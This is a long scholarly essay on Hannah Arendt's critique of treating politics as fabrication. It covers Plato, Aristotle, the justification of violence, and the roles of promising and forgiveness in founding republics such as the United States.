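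Hardly anyone has tried to build a city from Plato's plans or the many later utopias they inspired. Arendt said the few attempts quickly failed, mainly because the founders could not control the relationships between the people who lived there. She still thought the books were influential because they accustomed readers to the idea that someone with the right technique could construct a political community from a model. Plato modeled politics on craft even though he thought craftsmen scarcely worthy of citizenship, which Arendt took as a measure of how badly he wanted to be rid of the risks of action.

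### Is Plato's statesman really a craftsman?

Arendt treats Plato's dialogues the *Republic*, the *Statesman* and the *Laws* as stages in his thinking. But Socrates leads the conversation in the *Republic* and the Stranger leads it in the *Statesman*, and Zuckert argues in *The Stranger's Political Science* that they understand the relation between philosophy and politics very differently. Socrates says that cities will have no rest from evils until philosophers become kings. The Stranger says that under the rule of law, a man who openly questions his fellow citizens' opinions can expect to end up in court, as Socrates did. If Plato meant the two speakers to disagree, their speeches do not show a steady retreat from action.

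Arendt's claim that Plato made politics a matter of expertise is well supported. Rowe, a translator of the *Statesman*, notes that its Stranger calls all six familiar constitutions "not correct", including those that respect the law. They fall short of a seventh, in which the ruler has real political knowledge. The citizens' consent does not determine whether a constitution is correct.

It is less certain that Plato's expert gives orders like the master of a house. Fisher (2022), in *Statecraft and Self-Government*, argues that the true statesman of this dialogue governs none of the city's affairs directly. He starts from the Stranger's myth of a distant age when divine herdsmen looked after every human need and people had no families, cities or crafts. Then the gods let go, and human beings have had to take care of themselves ever since. Fisher reads the myth as correcting people who still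 expect a ruler to tend them like a flock. He also argues that the Stranger drops the distinctions he first used to search for the statesman. The comparison between city and household comes from the same early part of the conversation, so Arendt may have relied on it too much, although the Stranger does not expressly take it back.

The statesman instead weaves together citizens of two temperaments, the quick and vigorous and the calm. Left to themselves, the vigorous would start too many wars and the calm would fail to defend the city against attack. The statesman joins them by giving both groups true opinions about what is just and good, mostly through laws. He then entrusts them with the offices of general and judge and does not supervise their decisions. This also complicates Arendt's claim that Plato divided those who know from those who do, because a general knows how to fight a war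 but lacks the statesman's knowledge of whether the city should fight one.

Fisher's account weakens the comparison with a slave-owning household, but not the comparison with a craft. Just as a weaver begins by sorting the wool, the statesman must judge which characters are suitable, and he banishes those he cannot work into the fabric. He measures the result, as a sculptor measures a statue, by whether it avoids excess and deficiency. The citizens then run their own affairs according to opinions about justice that someone else has given them. Fisher calls this self-government, but it isn't what Arendt meant by action, because the citizens had no part in the most important discussion. Fisher limits his thesis to the *Statesman* and accepts that the philosopher-kings of the *Republic* may be as controlling as most readers suppose.

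The *Laws* does not fit Arendt's account perfectly either. In it, Plato recommends that lawgivers attach introductions to their laws, explaining to the citizens what each one is for. Arendt mentions these introductions and calls them a substitute for persuasion. But a craftsman does not explain his design to his materials, so Plato was not thinking of citizens simply as material.

### The difficult case of Aristotle

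Arendt was not entirely consistent about Aristotle. In *The Human Condition* she wrote that Plato "and, to a lesser degree, Aristotle" were the first to propose handling politics in the manner of fabrication, but in "What Is Authority?" she wrote that Aristotle was too aware of the difference between acting and making to take his examples from the crafts.

The second statement is wrong as it stands, because Aristotle accepted the craftsman as a model for founding a city but rejected the household as a model for governing one. In the *Politics* he says that a statesman, like a weaver or a shipbuilder, needs suitable material, namely a population and a territory. But he opens the work by attacking the view that a statesman, the manager of a household and a master of slaves differ only in how many people they rule, which is the claim Arendt found decisive in Plato's *Statesman*.

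Arendt thought Aristotle reintroduced rule into politics with a different argument, that nature itself distinguishes the younger from the older and intends the older to rule. She answered that the relationship between old and young is one of education, which ends when the young grow up, whereas politics takes place among adults. Aristotle's argument also conflicted with his own definition of the polis as a community of equals.

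But Arendt's argument leaves little room for Aristotle's view that citizens rule and are ruled in turn. Gourgouris develops this view in *Archē*, where he describes democracy as sharing rule among people who also know how to be ruled. In such a democracy, he writes, being ruled does not mean having no power. Athens filled most of its offices by lot for a year at a time, so a man who obeyed the market inspectors one year might be one of them the next. His position had little in common with a slave's, so Arendt was too quick to say that for the Greeks, command and obedience were by definition the relationship of master and slave. Her objection to rule is most convincing where those who command and those who obey never change places.

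Scholars have disputed Arendt's debt to Aristotle. Knight (2008) recalls that the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas saw *The Human Condition* as a systematic renewal of Aristotle's concept of *praxis*. Others have objected that a follower of Heidegger cannot be an Aristotelian, and some have replied that Heidegger was an unusually faithful reader of Aristotle. Her own writing suggests a simpler relationship, in which she borrowed Aristotle's distinction between acting and making and judged him by it.

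### Arendt's distance from Athens

*Arendt Against Athens* (Tsao, 2002) argues that Arendt deliberately attributes to the Greeks beliefs that contradict her own theory. Critics have often accused her of nostalgia for Athens at its height under Pericles in the fifth century BCE, when its citizens depended on the labor of women and slaves. Tsao argues that these critics have misread her. Her argument is easy to mistake for a story of decline, in which the Athenians practiced true politics until Plato spoiled it.

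One of these beliefs concerns law. Arendt reports that the Greeks ranked the lawgiver with the builder of the city wall, as someone whose work had to be finished before politics could begin. Ordinary citizens, not only philosophers, thus regarded laws as things that are made. The Romans understood a law as a relationship between people, and Arendt credits them with a political genius for legislation and founding that the Greeks lacked. If Tsao is right, Greek politics already involved making before Plato. Citizens had treated lawmaking as a preliminary to politics, and Plato and Aristotle promoted it to the highest political activity.

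Tsao's other main example is the funeral oration in which Pericles boasts that Athens needs no Homer to make its deeds immortal. His confidence conflicts with Arendt's view that deeds are forgotten unless somebody records them, though many readers have assumed she shared it. She remarks that even Achilles depended on a storyteller. She also thought a deed's meaning depends on the whole story that follows from it, so she could not agree with Pericles, as she presents him, that it does not matter whether Athens wins or loses.

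The best evidence comes from *Vita activa* (1960), Arendt's own German version of the book, where she added clarifications that most scholars writing in English had overlooked. In the English text she calls the polis "a kind of organized remembrance". In the German she explains that the Greeks, unlike the Romans, wanted to hold the past unchanged in a perpetual present. Tsao concludes that she found this wish futile and even hostile to action, since it left later generations nothing to do except admire their ancestors.

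He may overstate her hostility. His reading requires taking passages that sound admiring as ironic, and she did credit the Athenians' brief faith in acting together with having raised action above every other activity. But he shows that her case against Plato does not require Athens to have been a model city. She wrote that the "polis, properly speaking" is the organization of people that arises when they act and speak together, wherever they are, rather than a place with walls around it. Laborers can form one as well as Athenian gentlemen can.

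In *The Rule of the People* (2006), Markell argues that choosing between order and disorder makes sense only to people who already think of rule as a hierarchy. He observes that some theorists of democracy treat it as one type of regime among others and favor order and continuity, while their opponents value its unruliness and favor interruption and novelty. If order means that someone is in command, then freedom has to mean escaping that command. What Arendt called beginning does not fit either side of this choice, so her criticism of rule is not simply a preference for disorder.

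In Arendt's account, before Plato separated the Greek verbs for beginning and carrying through, to begin something was to start an enterprise that others would take up and carry through. Beginning therefore already involved continuity and cooperation. A town meeting that follows the same procedure every March can be a place where people begin things, if those who attend take up one another's proposals and act on them. A riot that interrupts the meeting may begin nothing, especially if the rioters are following orders.

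## Why politics understood as making invites violence

When Plato compared the ruler to a craftsman, he brought into political thought the force that craftsmen use on their materials. Arendt believed that this comparison had helped people to justify a great deal of later bloodshed, but she never set out her argument in one place. Its steps are scattered through *The Human Condition* and "What Is Authority?", and they go roughly as follows:

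1. All making does violence to some material.
2. If politics is making, its material is people.
3. In making, the end justifies the means, so limits on the means do not hold.
4. A maker may destroy a product that fails and start again.

Someone who accepts all this and sets out to make a society will find reasons to use violence against people and no reason in the task itself to stop.

### Wood and people

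Arendt thought making was literally violent. People can pick fruit without changing much in nature, but they have to kill a tree for its wood and tear iron and marble out of the ground. She also thought makers enjoy this violence. In her view, it is the most elemental experience of human strength and can give a person lifelong self-confidence, unlike the exhausting effort of labor.

An obvious objection is that "violence" means something different for wood than for people. A plank does not suffer and has not refused anything. When police beat a demonstrator, much of the wrong lies in her pain and in the refusal they override. If violence only means changing a thing by force, a cook who chops a cabbage is violent too. Arendt classes cooking as labor, so violence in this sense is not specific to making. We therefore cannot infer anything about killing people from the fact that making things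 involves killing trees.

Pointing out that people, unlike wood, can refuse does not refute Arendt's argument if it concerns the maker's attitude. A carpenter rightly never asks the wood for its consent. When a board splits, the carpenter looks for a better board or a different tool. Someone who brings this attitude to a population will treat a refusal as a carpenter treats a knot, as a fact about the material to work around or cut out. The attitude is harmless in the workshop because wood cannot refuse, so the difference between wood and people is what makes it dangerous in politics.

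Arendt sometimes went further. In a note in *The Human Condition*, she wrote that recent political history had shown "human material" to be no harmless metaphor, and she said the same of modern experiments in social engineering, biochemistry and brain surgery. The ancients, she added, thought of people as savage animals to be tamed when they had similar aims. She wrote that such projects can only "kill man" as man, though not necessarily as a living organism.

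This stretches killing to cover anything that destroys a person's capacity to act, however painlessly. A drug that left citizens healthy, content and unable to start anything new would count. Giving people such a drug would be terrible, but calling it killing risks making the argument circular. If treating people as material already kills them as human beings, the claim that it leads to violence only restates that premise. In *On Violence* (1970), Arendt used the word "violence" more narrowly, for force that people apply with implements to achieve something. By that definition, a government could treat its citizens as material without violence, so whether it will turn violent is a substantive question.

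### What a government works on

In her introduction to Arendt's book, Canovan quotes Mussolini, who admired Lenin as an artist who used men as his material, the way a sculptor uses marble. Most politicians would not describe their work this way. A transport minister who builds a railway works on steel and gravel, and a legislator who drafts a tenancy law works on sentences. It seems possible for politics to be a kind of making that does not use people as its material.

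Arendt described "making" laws and institutions and "making" men better or worse as the same delusion. There is good reason to connect them, since a tenancy law has no effect until landlords, tenants and judges change their behavior. Anyone who wants the law to be as reliable as a table has to get these people to fit it. Similarly, a minister who plans a railway has to do something about the families living on its route.

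Much of politics treats people as material to be fitted to a model, but landlords and tenants may have helped to write the law that binds them, and may be able to change it next year, which makes them partly its makers. Arendt distrusted the idea of a people that makes itself, and she classed democracies in which the people act as one collective body with one-man rule. She was right about cases where a majority fixes the model and everyone else has to fit it, but less fair to cases where the losers keep arguing and sometimes win the next vote. People become material to the extent that someone settles the model beforehand and those who must fit it cannot change it.

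Plato wanted citizens to obey willingly, yet as Arendt points out in *Between Past and Future*, he recommended tyranny as the government under which change is "easiest and most rapid". She thought he reached this conclusion by comparing politics to craft. If a new city is a product, the best person to make it is whoever can work on the material with the least interference, and a tyrant, who has the fewest people to consult, fits that description best.

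### Eggs and omelettes

Arendt's argument depends mostly on her claim about ends and means. She wrote that in fabrication the end justifies the means and also "produces and organizes them". The wood justifies killing the tree, and the table justifies destroying the wood. She found the same reasoning about politics in proverbs such as "you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs".

People often attribute this proverb to Lenin or Stalin. *You can't make an omelette without breaking eggs*, a blog post about its history, credits Walter Duranty, the Moscow correspondent of *The New York Times*, with making it popular. In his poem "Red Square", which the newspaper's magazine published in 1932, he granted that Russians might be hungry and short of clothes, but answered with the proverb. According to his biographer S. J. Taylor, the proverb became the standard rationalization of Stalin's first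 Five-Year Plan, a period that included the brutal collectivization of farms and a famine.

In "What Is Authority?", Arendt put the proverb alongside two similar claims: you cannot make a table without killing trees, you cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, and you cannot make a republic without killing people. She thought this reasoning made Machiavelli's and Robespierre's case for violence plausible. The first two claims are true because tables are made of wood and omelettes are made of eggs. The third needs evidence, for example about whether the people killed would have accepted a republic anyway, but someone who hears it after the other two may not think to ask for any. Also, breaking eggs is necessary for making an omelette but does not guarantee one.

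Arendt's early Cold War essay "The Eggs Speak Up" takes its title from the saying that you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. As in "The Ex-Communists", she was worried about people on her own side. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Amor Mundi* (2013) quotes her warning that democratic society is under threat as soon as democracy becomes a "cause", because people will then probably judge actions and opinions by ultimate ends "and not on their inherent merit". Suppose an official lies to a legislative committee to protect democracy from its enemies. If the committee's members find out and excuse him because of his goal, they have agreed that officials may deceive the people's representatives. Goodreads' *Essays in Understanding, 1930-1954 Quotes* includes a related remark, that a bad action for even the most beautiful ideal "makes our common world a little worse".

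### Can rights limit the means?

Arendt thought it was useless to say, as most people would, that an end justifies some means and not others. To talk of ends that do not justify all means is "to speak in paradoxes", she wrote, because an end is by definition what justifies the means.

This is a mistake, because an end can be a reason to do some things without being a sufficient reason to do anything at all. Wanting to catch a train is a reason to run, but not to push someone off the platform. Even in making things, the end doesn't justify every means. Nobody finds it paradoxical that a carpenter who needs wood may not steal a neighbor's oak.

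Arendt had a better argument in the same passage. The rule against stealing oak comes from a moral system that the carpenter shares with the neighbor, not from carpentry. She thought that people who insist that "not all means are permissible" take such a system for granted at a time when nobody can. She had watched ordinary moral limits give way in Germany. She also thought that when people talk in terms of means and ends, any limit they add tends to fail, because once they have agreed on a goal, they see each restriction as an obstacle to it.

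Immanuel Kant tried to limit means-end thinking by declaring that every human being is an end in himself, whom nobody may use merely as a means. Arendt recognized that he wanted to keep such thinking out of political action, but she thought he had not escaped it. In a workshop, an end stops being an end once the maker reaches it. The finished chair becomes a means to comfort, and comfort may become a means to something else. The German writer G. E. Lessing had asked the utilitarians of his time, "And what is the use of use?" Kant stopped this chain of means and ends by making man the supreme end, but this allowed man to treat everything else, including the earth, as a mere means.

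Arendt's complaint is reasonable as a defense of the earth, but it does not show that Kant's rule fails to protect people. We can state the rule without the word "end", as a limit on what anyone may do to a person without that person's agreement, whatever the purpose.

A right not to be tortured forbids the police to torture anyone, even if the government believes that torture would reduce crime. Some police officers break the rule. When somebody stops them, it is usually a judge, a journalist or a colleague who refuses to take part, so the right depends on people who are free to contradict those in charge. Arendt could accept this, since she had herself appealed to the Constitution and the Bill of Rights when she argued against the ex-Communists. Rights can limit the means of a government that treats politics as making, but they are most secure where politics already consists of more than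 making.

Another way to permit some violence but not too much is to accept it reluctantly as the lesser evil. In a 1964 essay excerpted on the quotation site WIST (2021), Arendt observed that people who choose the lesser evil "forget very quickly that they chose evil". This is a sharp account of how officials get used to what they do. But she had also written, in another passage on the Goodreads page, that lesser evils have "invariably" led to greater ones, and this can't be right. In *Hannah Arendt's Reflections on Violence and Power*, Bernstein (2011) recalls that Arendt called in the 1940s for a Jewish army to fight Hitler. She was right to want that war fought, and it is hard to defend any war except as the lesser evil.

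### Starting again

A carpenter who breaks up a bad table harms nobody. A government can usually discard a failed policy just as harmlessly, as the United States did when it repealed Prohibition in 1933, after thirteen years. But if the government is trying to make a purified society or a new type of human being, the faulty product consists of people, and discarding it means getting rid of them.

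Killing does not give the makers a fresh start. The victims have relatives, the neighbors know who informed on whom, and the killers now fear revenge. Arendt held that nobody can undo a deed. A regime that kills people to correct its mistakes therefore adds to the consequences it must deal with, and may conclude that it needs to kill more.

Governments can also reshape a society gently. Over the last half century, many have tried to make smoking rare. They taxed cigarettes, required warnings on the packets and banned smoking in restaurants, and millions of people quit. Officials pictured the result in advance and treated smokers' habits as something to shape. Yet they used hardly any violence beyond the ordinary enforcement of fines, which every law relies on, including laws that citizens have made by acting together. Peisistratus, Arendt's own example of a mild tyrant, is also a problem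 for her argument. She could still object that citizens in these cases have too little say, but that objection is separate from the one about violence and would be just as serious if no government ever hurt anybody.

### When thinkers began to praise violence

Arendt thought that making had always involved violence, but she said that theorists who modeled politics on making did not praise violence before the modern age. From Plato onward, they regarded it as an instrument that needed an end "to justify and limit it". They considered contemplation the highest human capacity, so they saw nothing especially glorious in any kind of activity. She was speaking only of theorists, because poets had celebrated warriors since Homer.

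In her account, this changed when people came to believe that they can know only what they have made and that man is above all a maker. Contemplation lost its high rank, and the violence that had always been part of comparing politics to a craft became explicit. Revolutionaries combined the old Roman enthusiasm for founding a state with the conviction that violence was the only means of making one. The Romans had revered their founding as a past event, but Machiavelli and Robespierre wanted to carry out a new one and believed that so great an end justified every means. Robespierre defended his Terror as "the despotism of liberty against tyranny". Arendt made an exception for the American Revolution, in which she thought violence had hardly gone beyond regular warfare.

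Arendt found the modern view summed up in Marx's statement in *Capital* that violence is the midwife of every old society pregnant with a new one. This is odd evidence for a theory about making, because a midwife helps with a birth that is already under way and hopes it goes smoothly, but does not design the child. Arendt also cites a passage in which Marx says that conquest, enslavement, robbery and murder play the great part in actual history, but this sounds more like a grim description than praise.

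Her history also weakens her claim about means. If theorists pictured politics as making for two thousand years and still thought that an end should limit violence, then picturing it that way does not by itself remove the limits. On her account, modern revolutionaries had also stopped ranking anything above making. A founder who expects to answer to God, for example, has a reason for restraint that does not come from the plan, though the Crusades showed that this reason is not very dependable.

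### Power and violence

Arendt returned to the subject in *On Violence*, when many student radicals were defending violence. According to Bernstein, the essay grew out of a heated panel discussion in New York three years earlier on whether violence can be legitimate. The linguist Noam Chomsky was also on the panel, and the writer Susan Sontag joined in from the audience.

Arendt noticed that theorists on the left and the right both saw violence as power at its most flagrant. This makes sense if politics is a matter of who rules whom, because power then means getting other people to obey, and a gun does that effectively. For Arendt, however, power belongs to people who act together, never to one of them alone. Violence relies on implements that multiply a person's strength, and it is always a means to something else. Her distinction between power and violence is therefore close to her older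 one between action and work. She wrote that power and violence "are opposites; where one rules absolutely, the other is absent". Violence can make people obey at once and can destroy their power, but it cannot create power.

The objection to violence is practical as well as moral. A founder who relies on violence may destroy what a new state most needs to last, which is people willing to keep it going together.

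Revolutions provide the main evidence that power does not come from weapons. David Arndt (2019), in *Rethinking the Classical Legacy*, points out that if it did, well-armed governments would always defeat poorly armed rebels, but some ruthless dictatorships have collapsed when soldiers and police stopped obeying orders, as in Manila in 1986, Prague in 1989 and Belgrade in 2000. Arendt herself observed that even slave owners depended less on superior weapons than on their solidarity with one another. Arndt concludes that she had two levels of power in mind, and that power over others always rests on the more basic power of a group to do things together.

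His examples are all revolutions that succeeded. Arendt cited Hungary in 1956, where soldiers joined the rebels and weapons changed hands within hours. But Soviet troops kept obeying orders and crushed the revolution less than two weeks after it began. Arendt's theory allows for this, since she thought violence can always destroy power, but it also implies that the power of people acting together gives little protection against an army that stays loyal.

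The slave owners are a more serious problem. They had power in Arendt's sense and used it to keep other people enslaved, so acting together can organize violence as well as replace it. She admitted that her distinctions are rarely clear-cut in the real world. Bernstein defends them because they fit her ideas about plurality, persuasion and public freedom, and he concludes that "political violence" is, strictly speaking, a contradiction in terms. But that conclusion does little to explain why well-organized citizens sometimes support a massacre.

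### Sartre and Fanon

Arendt directed some of her harshest criticism at the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, who wrote the preface to Frantz Fanon's *The Wretched of the Earth* (1961). Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique who had joined the Algerian struggle for independence, defended violence against colonial rule in the book. Sartre declared in the preface that to shoot a European was to kill two birds with one stone, because it left a dead man and a free man. He wrote that "irrepressible violence" is "man recreating himself", a view that makes the rebel both the craftsman and the product.

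Arendt called this an irresponsible glorification of violence. According to Bernstein, she added that Marx could never have written the sentence about shooting a European. That remark is in tension with her reading, twelve years earlier, of Marx's description of violence as a midwife. She was kinder to Fanon, who she thought had more doubts about violence than his admirers did. She cited his warning that total brutality, if nobody combats it immediately, will defeat a movement within a few weeks.

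*In Arendt's own words* (2008) summarizes Arendt's view that rage and violence are sometimes justified, and quotes her as saying that violence is rational "to the extent that it is effective in reaching the end". But nobody can be sure of its consequences, so violence makes most sense for short-term goals, and even then the means may overwhelm the end. People who attack a prison camp to free the inmates will know by evening whether they have succeeded, but the leaders of a campaign to create a new humanity will never be able to say that it has worked, so they can always ask for more violence.

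Sartre's defenders could answer that colonial rule left Algerians no public realm in which to persuade anybody. Arendt separated liberation from freedom, which Bernstein considers one of her most important insights. On this distinction, violence might get rid of the French, but Algerians could become free citizens only by acting together afterwards. This is sensible advice for after independence, but it doesn't much help people who are still trying to win it.

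Arendt's comments on American students weakened her argument. She supported the early civil rights movement and even joined students who were occupying a building at the University of Chicago. Yet she wrote that "serious violence" entered the student movement only with Black Power, and that Black students wanted to lower academic standards. Bernstein finds some of these remarks shockingly offensive but still thinks her distinction between power and violence is worth keeping. He is probably right, but her remarks also show how easily someone can call an occupation "power" when friends are involved and treat strangers' demands as "violence".

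### Action and violence

Arendt thought action has its own risks. She wrote that it tends to break through every limit and boundary, which is why she counted moderation among the chief political virtues. She also held that people who act always become guilty of consequences they did not intend. A rent strike, for example, might end in a fight between the tenants and men the landlord has hired. Making is more limited in this respect, because it ends when the object is finished.

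The difference, if there is one, is where the violence comes from. Making requires force from the start, because materials such as wood have to be cut, while people who act together need one another's agreement. A peaceful march that turns into a riot has gone wrong, whereas planners who send in the police to clear a district for their model suburb are using force as part of the plan. Arendt also thought that action has its own remedies, such as forgiving, which fabrication lacks.

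A lynch mob does not fit this account. Its members act together and come to commit violence, but none of them has a blueprint for society. Arendt could reply that they are not acting in her sense, because they deny that their victim is their equal. But if she defines action to exclude all violence, she can no longer compare it with making to show that making is more violent.

### Necessity, tendency or temptation

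Mild tyrants and anti-smoking campaigns show that politics understood as making does not necessarily lead to violence. It may still tend to, but establishing that would require comparing governments that treated politics as making with governments that did not, and allowing for the effects of war, hunger and fear. Arendt did not attempt this comparison, and it might not turn out as she expected. Genghis Khan's armies, for example, killed enormous numbers of people without any plan to make a new kind of society.

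Arendt makes a good case that thinking of politics as making tempts people to violence. When violence looks useful, they already have an excuse for it. They can describe the victims as material and say that the finished product will justify killing them. The comparison with making has helped intelligent people accept things they had reasons to reject. Plato wanted to avoid force but ended up recommending a tyrant, and Robespierre defended despotism even though he wanted liberty.

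The temptation is harder to resist when the goal is far off, because nobody can yet check whether the sacrifices were worth it. It is also harder to resist when the people who suffer under the plan have no way to object. For example, no Soviet newspaper would have printed a starving peasant's reply to the poem about the omelette that Duranty published in New York.

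## Promises, forgiveness and the founding of a republic

People who act together can neither foresee nor undo what they start. Near the end of the chapter on action in *The Human Condition*, Arendt proposed forgiving as the remedy for irreversibility and promising as the remedy for unpredictability.

Arendt thought forgiveness and promising were unusual remedies because they belong to action itself. Labor and work both need help from outside themselves. Laborers would repeat the same effort forever without the tools and the lasting world that work provides. Makers can say what each thing is useful for, but they need action and speech to give making itself a meaning. People who act can repair the trouble they cause only by acting again. In Arendt's view, they need each other to do it, because nobody can forgive himself or feel bound by a promise made only to himself.

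### Forgiving

Suppose the founder of the tenants' union misread the law and called a rent strike that got a neighbor evicted. Arendt wrote that without forgiveness our capacity to act would "be confined to one single deed from which we could never recover". The founder would remain the person who caused the eviction, and might never dare to start anything again.

Arendt regarded revenge as the automatic, predictable reaction to a wrong, one that ties both sides to the original deed. Forgiving is the one reaction that nobody can predict, so it frees both the person who forgives and the person who did the harm. She called punishment an alternative to forgiveness but not its opposite, because it also tries to end something that could otherwise go on forever. She added that people cannot forgive what they cannot punish, and she placed the worst crimes of her own time beyond both forgiveness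 and punishment.

Arendt credited Jesus of Nazareth with discovering the role of forgiveness in human affairs, and thought the discovery also made sense in secular terms. In her reading, he taught that people must forgive each other before they can hope for God's forgiveness, because wrongdoers "know not what they do". That reason covers the ordinary harm people cause when they can't foresee the results of their actions, but not deliberate evil, which she thought was rare. She also thought that forgiving someone requires only respect for the person, not love.

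Arendt's claim that forgiving can "undo" a deed is too strong, since the neighbor still has to find somewhere to live. Forgiveness changes what the two of them can do next. It is also hard to practice on a large scale, because an institution can release a killer from punishment but cannot forgive him on behalf of the victim's family. After apartheid, a South African committee could grant amnesty to people who fully disclosed their political crimes, whether or not the victims' families agreed. The family of Steve Biko, an activist who had died in police custody, challenged this in court and lost.

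### Promising and sovereignty

Action is unpredictable partly because other people respond to it in their own ways. Arendt added that people cannot guarantee today who they will be tomorrow. Promises reduce both kinds of uncertainty, but only in limited areas. She compared them to islands of certainty in an ocean of uncertainty, and warned that they lose their binding power when people use them to "map out a path secured in all directions".

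A promise is meant to settle less than a blueprint. Tenants who promise one another to withhold the March rent have agreed on one action and left their other decisions open. If they tried to fix every decision for the next ten years, they would be drawing up a blueprint, which they would probably abandon the first time something unexpected happened.

This is also Arendt's alternative to sovereignty, by which she meant complete mastery of oneself and independence from everyone else. Philosophers have usually identified freedom with sovereignty and attributed our lack of it to weakness. Arendt replied that strength is irrelevant, because even a powerful god is not sovereign if there are other gods. Nobody can be sovereign in a world of many people. Those who try end up either dominating others or, like the Stoics, retreating into an imaginary world where others do not count.

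Rousseau thought it absurd for the will to bind itself for the future. Arndt, drawing on Arendt, concludes instead that people who avoid long-term commitments lose freedom because they can do less. For example, a tenant who refuses to promise anything can still act alone but cannot take part in a rent strike, which needs other people. Arendt even allowed that a group bound by promises gains a limited kind of sovereignty, since it can count on part of its future.

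Arendt's argument is effective against the ideal of total control. But a colony that demands sovereignty usually wants only to stop foreigners from governing it, and nothing she wrote about plurality gives a reason to oppose that.

### Walls and treaties

A constitution is difficult to place in Arendt's distinction between action and fabrication, because people agree to it, as they agree to a promise, but somebody also drafts it as a durable object. The Greeks ranked the lawgiver with the builder of the city wall and treated a constitution as a product. They could commission a foreigner to write their laws, although only citizens could take part in the politics that followed. If they were right, every republic begins with fabrication, and action can start only after the laws have been made.

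Arendt preferred the Roman view of law. In *On Revolution*, she explained that the Latin word for law, *lex*, originally meant a connection between parties whom circumstances had brought together (Arendt, 1963). Roman law was in this sense a kind of treaty. The Twelve Tables, Rome's first written code, settled a conflict between the patricians, who were the hereditary upper class, and the plebeians. In Virgil's *Aeneid*, the war between the Trojan newcomers and the native Italians ends with both peoples unconquered and joined under equal laws.

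The Romans also saw a founding as unfinished. In *Between Past and Future*, Arendt derives their word for authority, *auctoritas*, from a verb meaning "to augment". The Senate had no power of its own, but it added weight to the people's decisions by connecting them with the founding of the city. The Romans distinguished the *auctor*, who inspired an enterprise, from the *artifex*, who merely built it. Cato called their constitution "the work of no single man and of no single time", unlike a table, which one person can make and finish.

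This picture of Rome is flattering. Virgil wrote for Augustus, who had ended the republic, and in 146 BCE the Roman army destroyed Carthage instead of making its people partners. But however well or badly the Romans lived up to it, the idea of law as a treaty explains how a law can bind people who have neither a commander nor a craftsman above them.

### Two revolutions

Arendt thought the American colonists had rediscovered this idea by necessity. In 1620, the passengers on the *Mayflower* were outside the territory where they had permission to settle, and before building anything they agreed to form a "civil Body Politick". They plainly feared one another, but they trusted that their promises would hold without force behind them. In 1639, settlers in Connecticut drew up the Fundamental Orders. A royal charter confirmed these in 1662, and in 1776 the state adopted the charter almost unchanged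 as its constitution.

Arendt distinguished such agreements from the better-known social contract, in which individuals consent to a ruler and give up power in return for protection. People who promise things to one another instead gain power they did not have separately. By 1776, the colonists had been governing themselves in townships and assemblies for a century and a half. When they renounced the king, their promises to one another remained in force.

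The French had no such promises to rely on. Their society rested on the privileges of different orders under a king, and its bonds dissolved when the monarchy fell. The revolutionaries then made the will of the nation the source of both power and law, as the king's will had been. But a will can change overnight, so no constitution could bind it, and France went through fourteen constitutions between 1789 and 1875. Arendt argued that the French leaders also mistook the violence of an unorganized crowd for power, and that this violence swept them away. The Americans located power in the people but made a written constitution the source of law.

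The comparison is suggestive, but the two countries differed in too many ways for it to prove much. Arendt herself acknowledged that the Americans were lucky to rebel against a limited monarchy and to have less poverty. Topf (2019), in *Foundation and Revolution*, complains that she never really explains why Americans accepted their new governments as legitimate. Topf is also surprised that she ignores the committees of correspondence, which the colonies set up from 1773 to coordinate their resistance and which would have been good evidence for her.

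### Did the founders make the Constitution?

Topf argues that Americans trusted their constitutions because they believed they were making them. They constantly wrote about framing, erecting and molding governments. Like Vico, many educated people trusted their knowledge of what they had made themselves, so a government built from scratch seemed reliable. If Topf is right, the belief that Arendt blamed for so much violence helped to secure the republic she most admired. But the French revolutionaries were also confident in making things, so this cannot explain why the American constitutions lasted and the French ones did not.

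Arendt's own account contains a good deal of making. She reports that the founders collected examples of republican constitutions, "ancient and modern, real and fictitious", and she compares the finished document to a building. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Topf cites, finds her inconsistent about whether framing a constitution is making or acting. Her best answer is that "constitution" can mean either the document, which is a product, or the act by which people constitute themselves as a political body.

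The drafting differed from carpentry because the people who would live under the Constitution could object to its design and change it. James Madison arrived in Philadelphia in 1787 with a plan for the new government, including a national veto over state laws and a Senate in which large states had more votes. His plan shaped the result, but the other delegates rejected the veto and gave every state an equal vote in the Senate. Critics in the states then demanded a bill of rights, which became part of the Constitution in 1791.

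A carpenter can use one drawing for many tables, but the European experts who borrowed heavily from the American Constitution after the First World War got very different results. Within fifteen years, more than half of Europe lived under some kind of dictatorship. Arendt argued that this happened because governments had imposed the new constitutions on people who had not constituted anything themselves. The American model was clearly not enough to prevent dictatorship, though military defeat and economic depression surely mattered as well.

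Arendt argued that the American Constitution's authority lies in its capacity for amendment. Ackerman (2013) interprets her constitutional theory as an attempt to overcome the supposed opposition between established law and ongoing politics. For example, citizens who amend a constitution begin something new while keeping the agreement they inherited.

### People who made no promise

Nearly a fifth of the people in the United States in 1790 were slaves, and nobody had asked for their agreement to the Constitution. The delegates in Philadelphia barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and required the return of those who escaped. Arendt wrote of settlers making covenants in an "uncharted wilderness", although other people already lived there. The *Mayflower* passengers built Plymouth on the site of Patuxet, a Native village that an epidemic had emptied a few years earlier.

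These facts undermine her picture of a founding without much violence, because slavery required daily violence. They also show that mutual promises create equality only among those who make them. Arndt describes how oligarchs can treat one another as equals while ruling everyone else, and the American republic was such an arrangement for enslaved people. The union the founders hoped would be perpetual broke apart over slavery in 1861, and restoring it took a war that killed more than 600,000 people.

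Arendt could have criticized the founders by her own standards. If law is a treaty between strangers, the United States failed that standard when it broke many of its treaties with Native nations. She came closer to this criticism in "Civil Disobedience" (1970), where she acknowledged that the original compact had excluded Black and Native Americans and suggested a constitutional amendment addressed explicitly to Black Americans. The correction was late, but it followed from her view that a founding remains open to additions.

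Even a fair agreement binds people who never made it, since most citizens are born into their country's laws. Arendt compared laws to the rules of a game, which we accept because we want to play. Arndt points out that we usually don't choose our communities the way we choose our games. Her comparison therefore justifies a law only if newcomers have a real chance to change it.

### Honig on Arendt and Derrida

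The founders had a similar difficulty, because people who meet to write the first constitution have no constitutional authority to do so. Arendt looked for an answer in the Declaration of Independence, where Jefferson wrote, "We hold these truths to be self-evident". She noticed that "We hold" expresses an agreement, whereas a self-evident truth compels everyone and needs no agreement. She thought the republic rested on the agreement. The founders began by deliberating and making promises, which set the principle for those who came after them.

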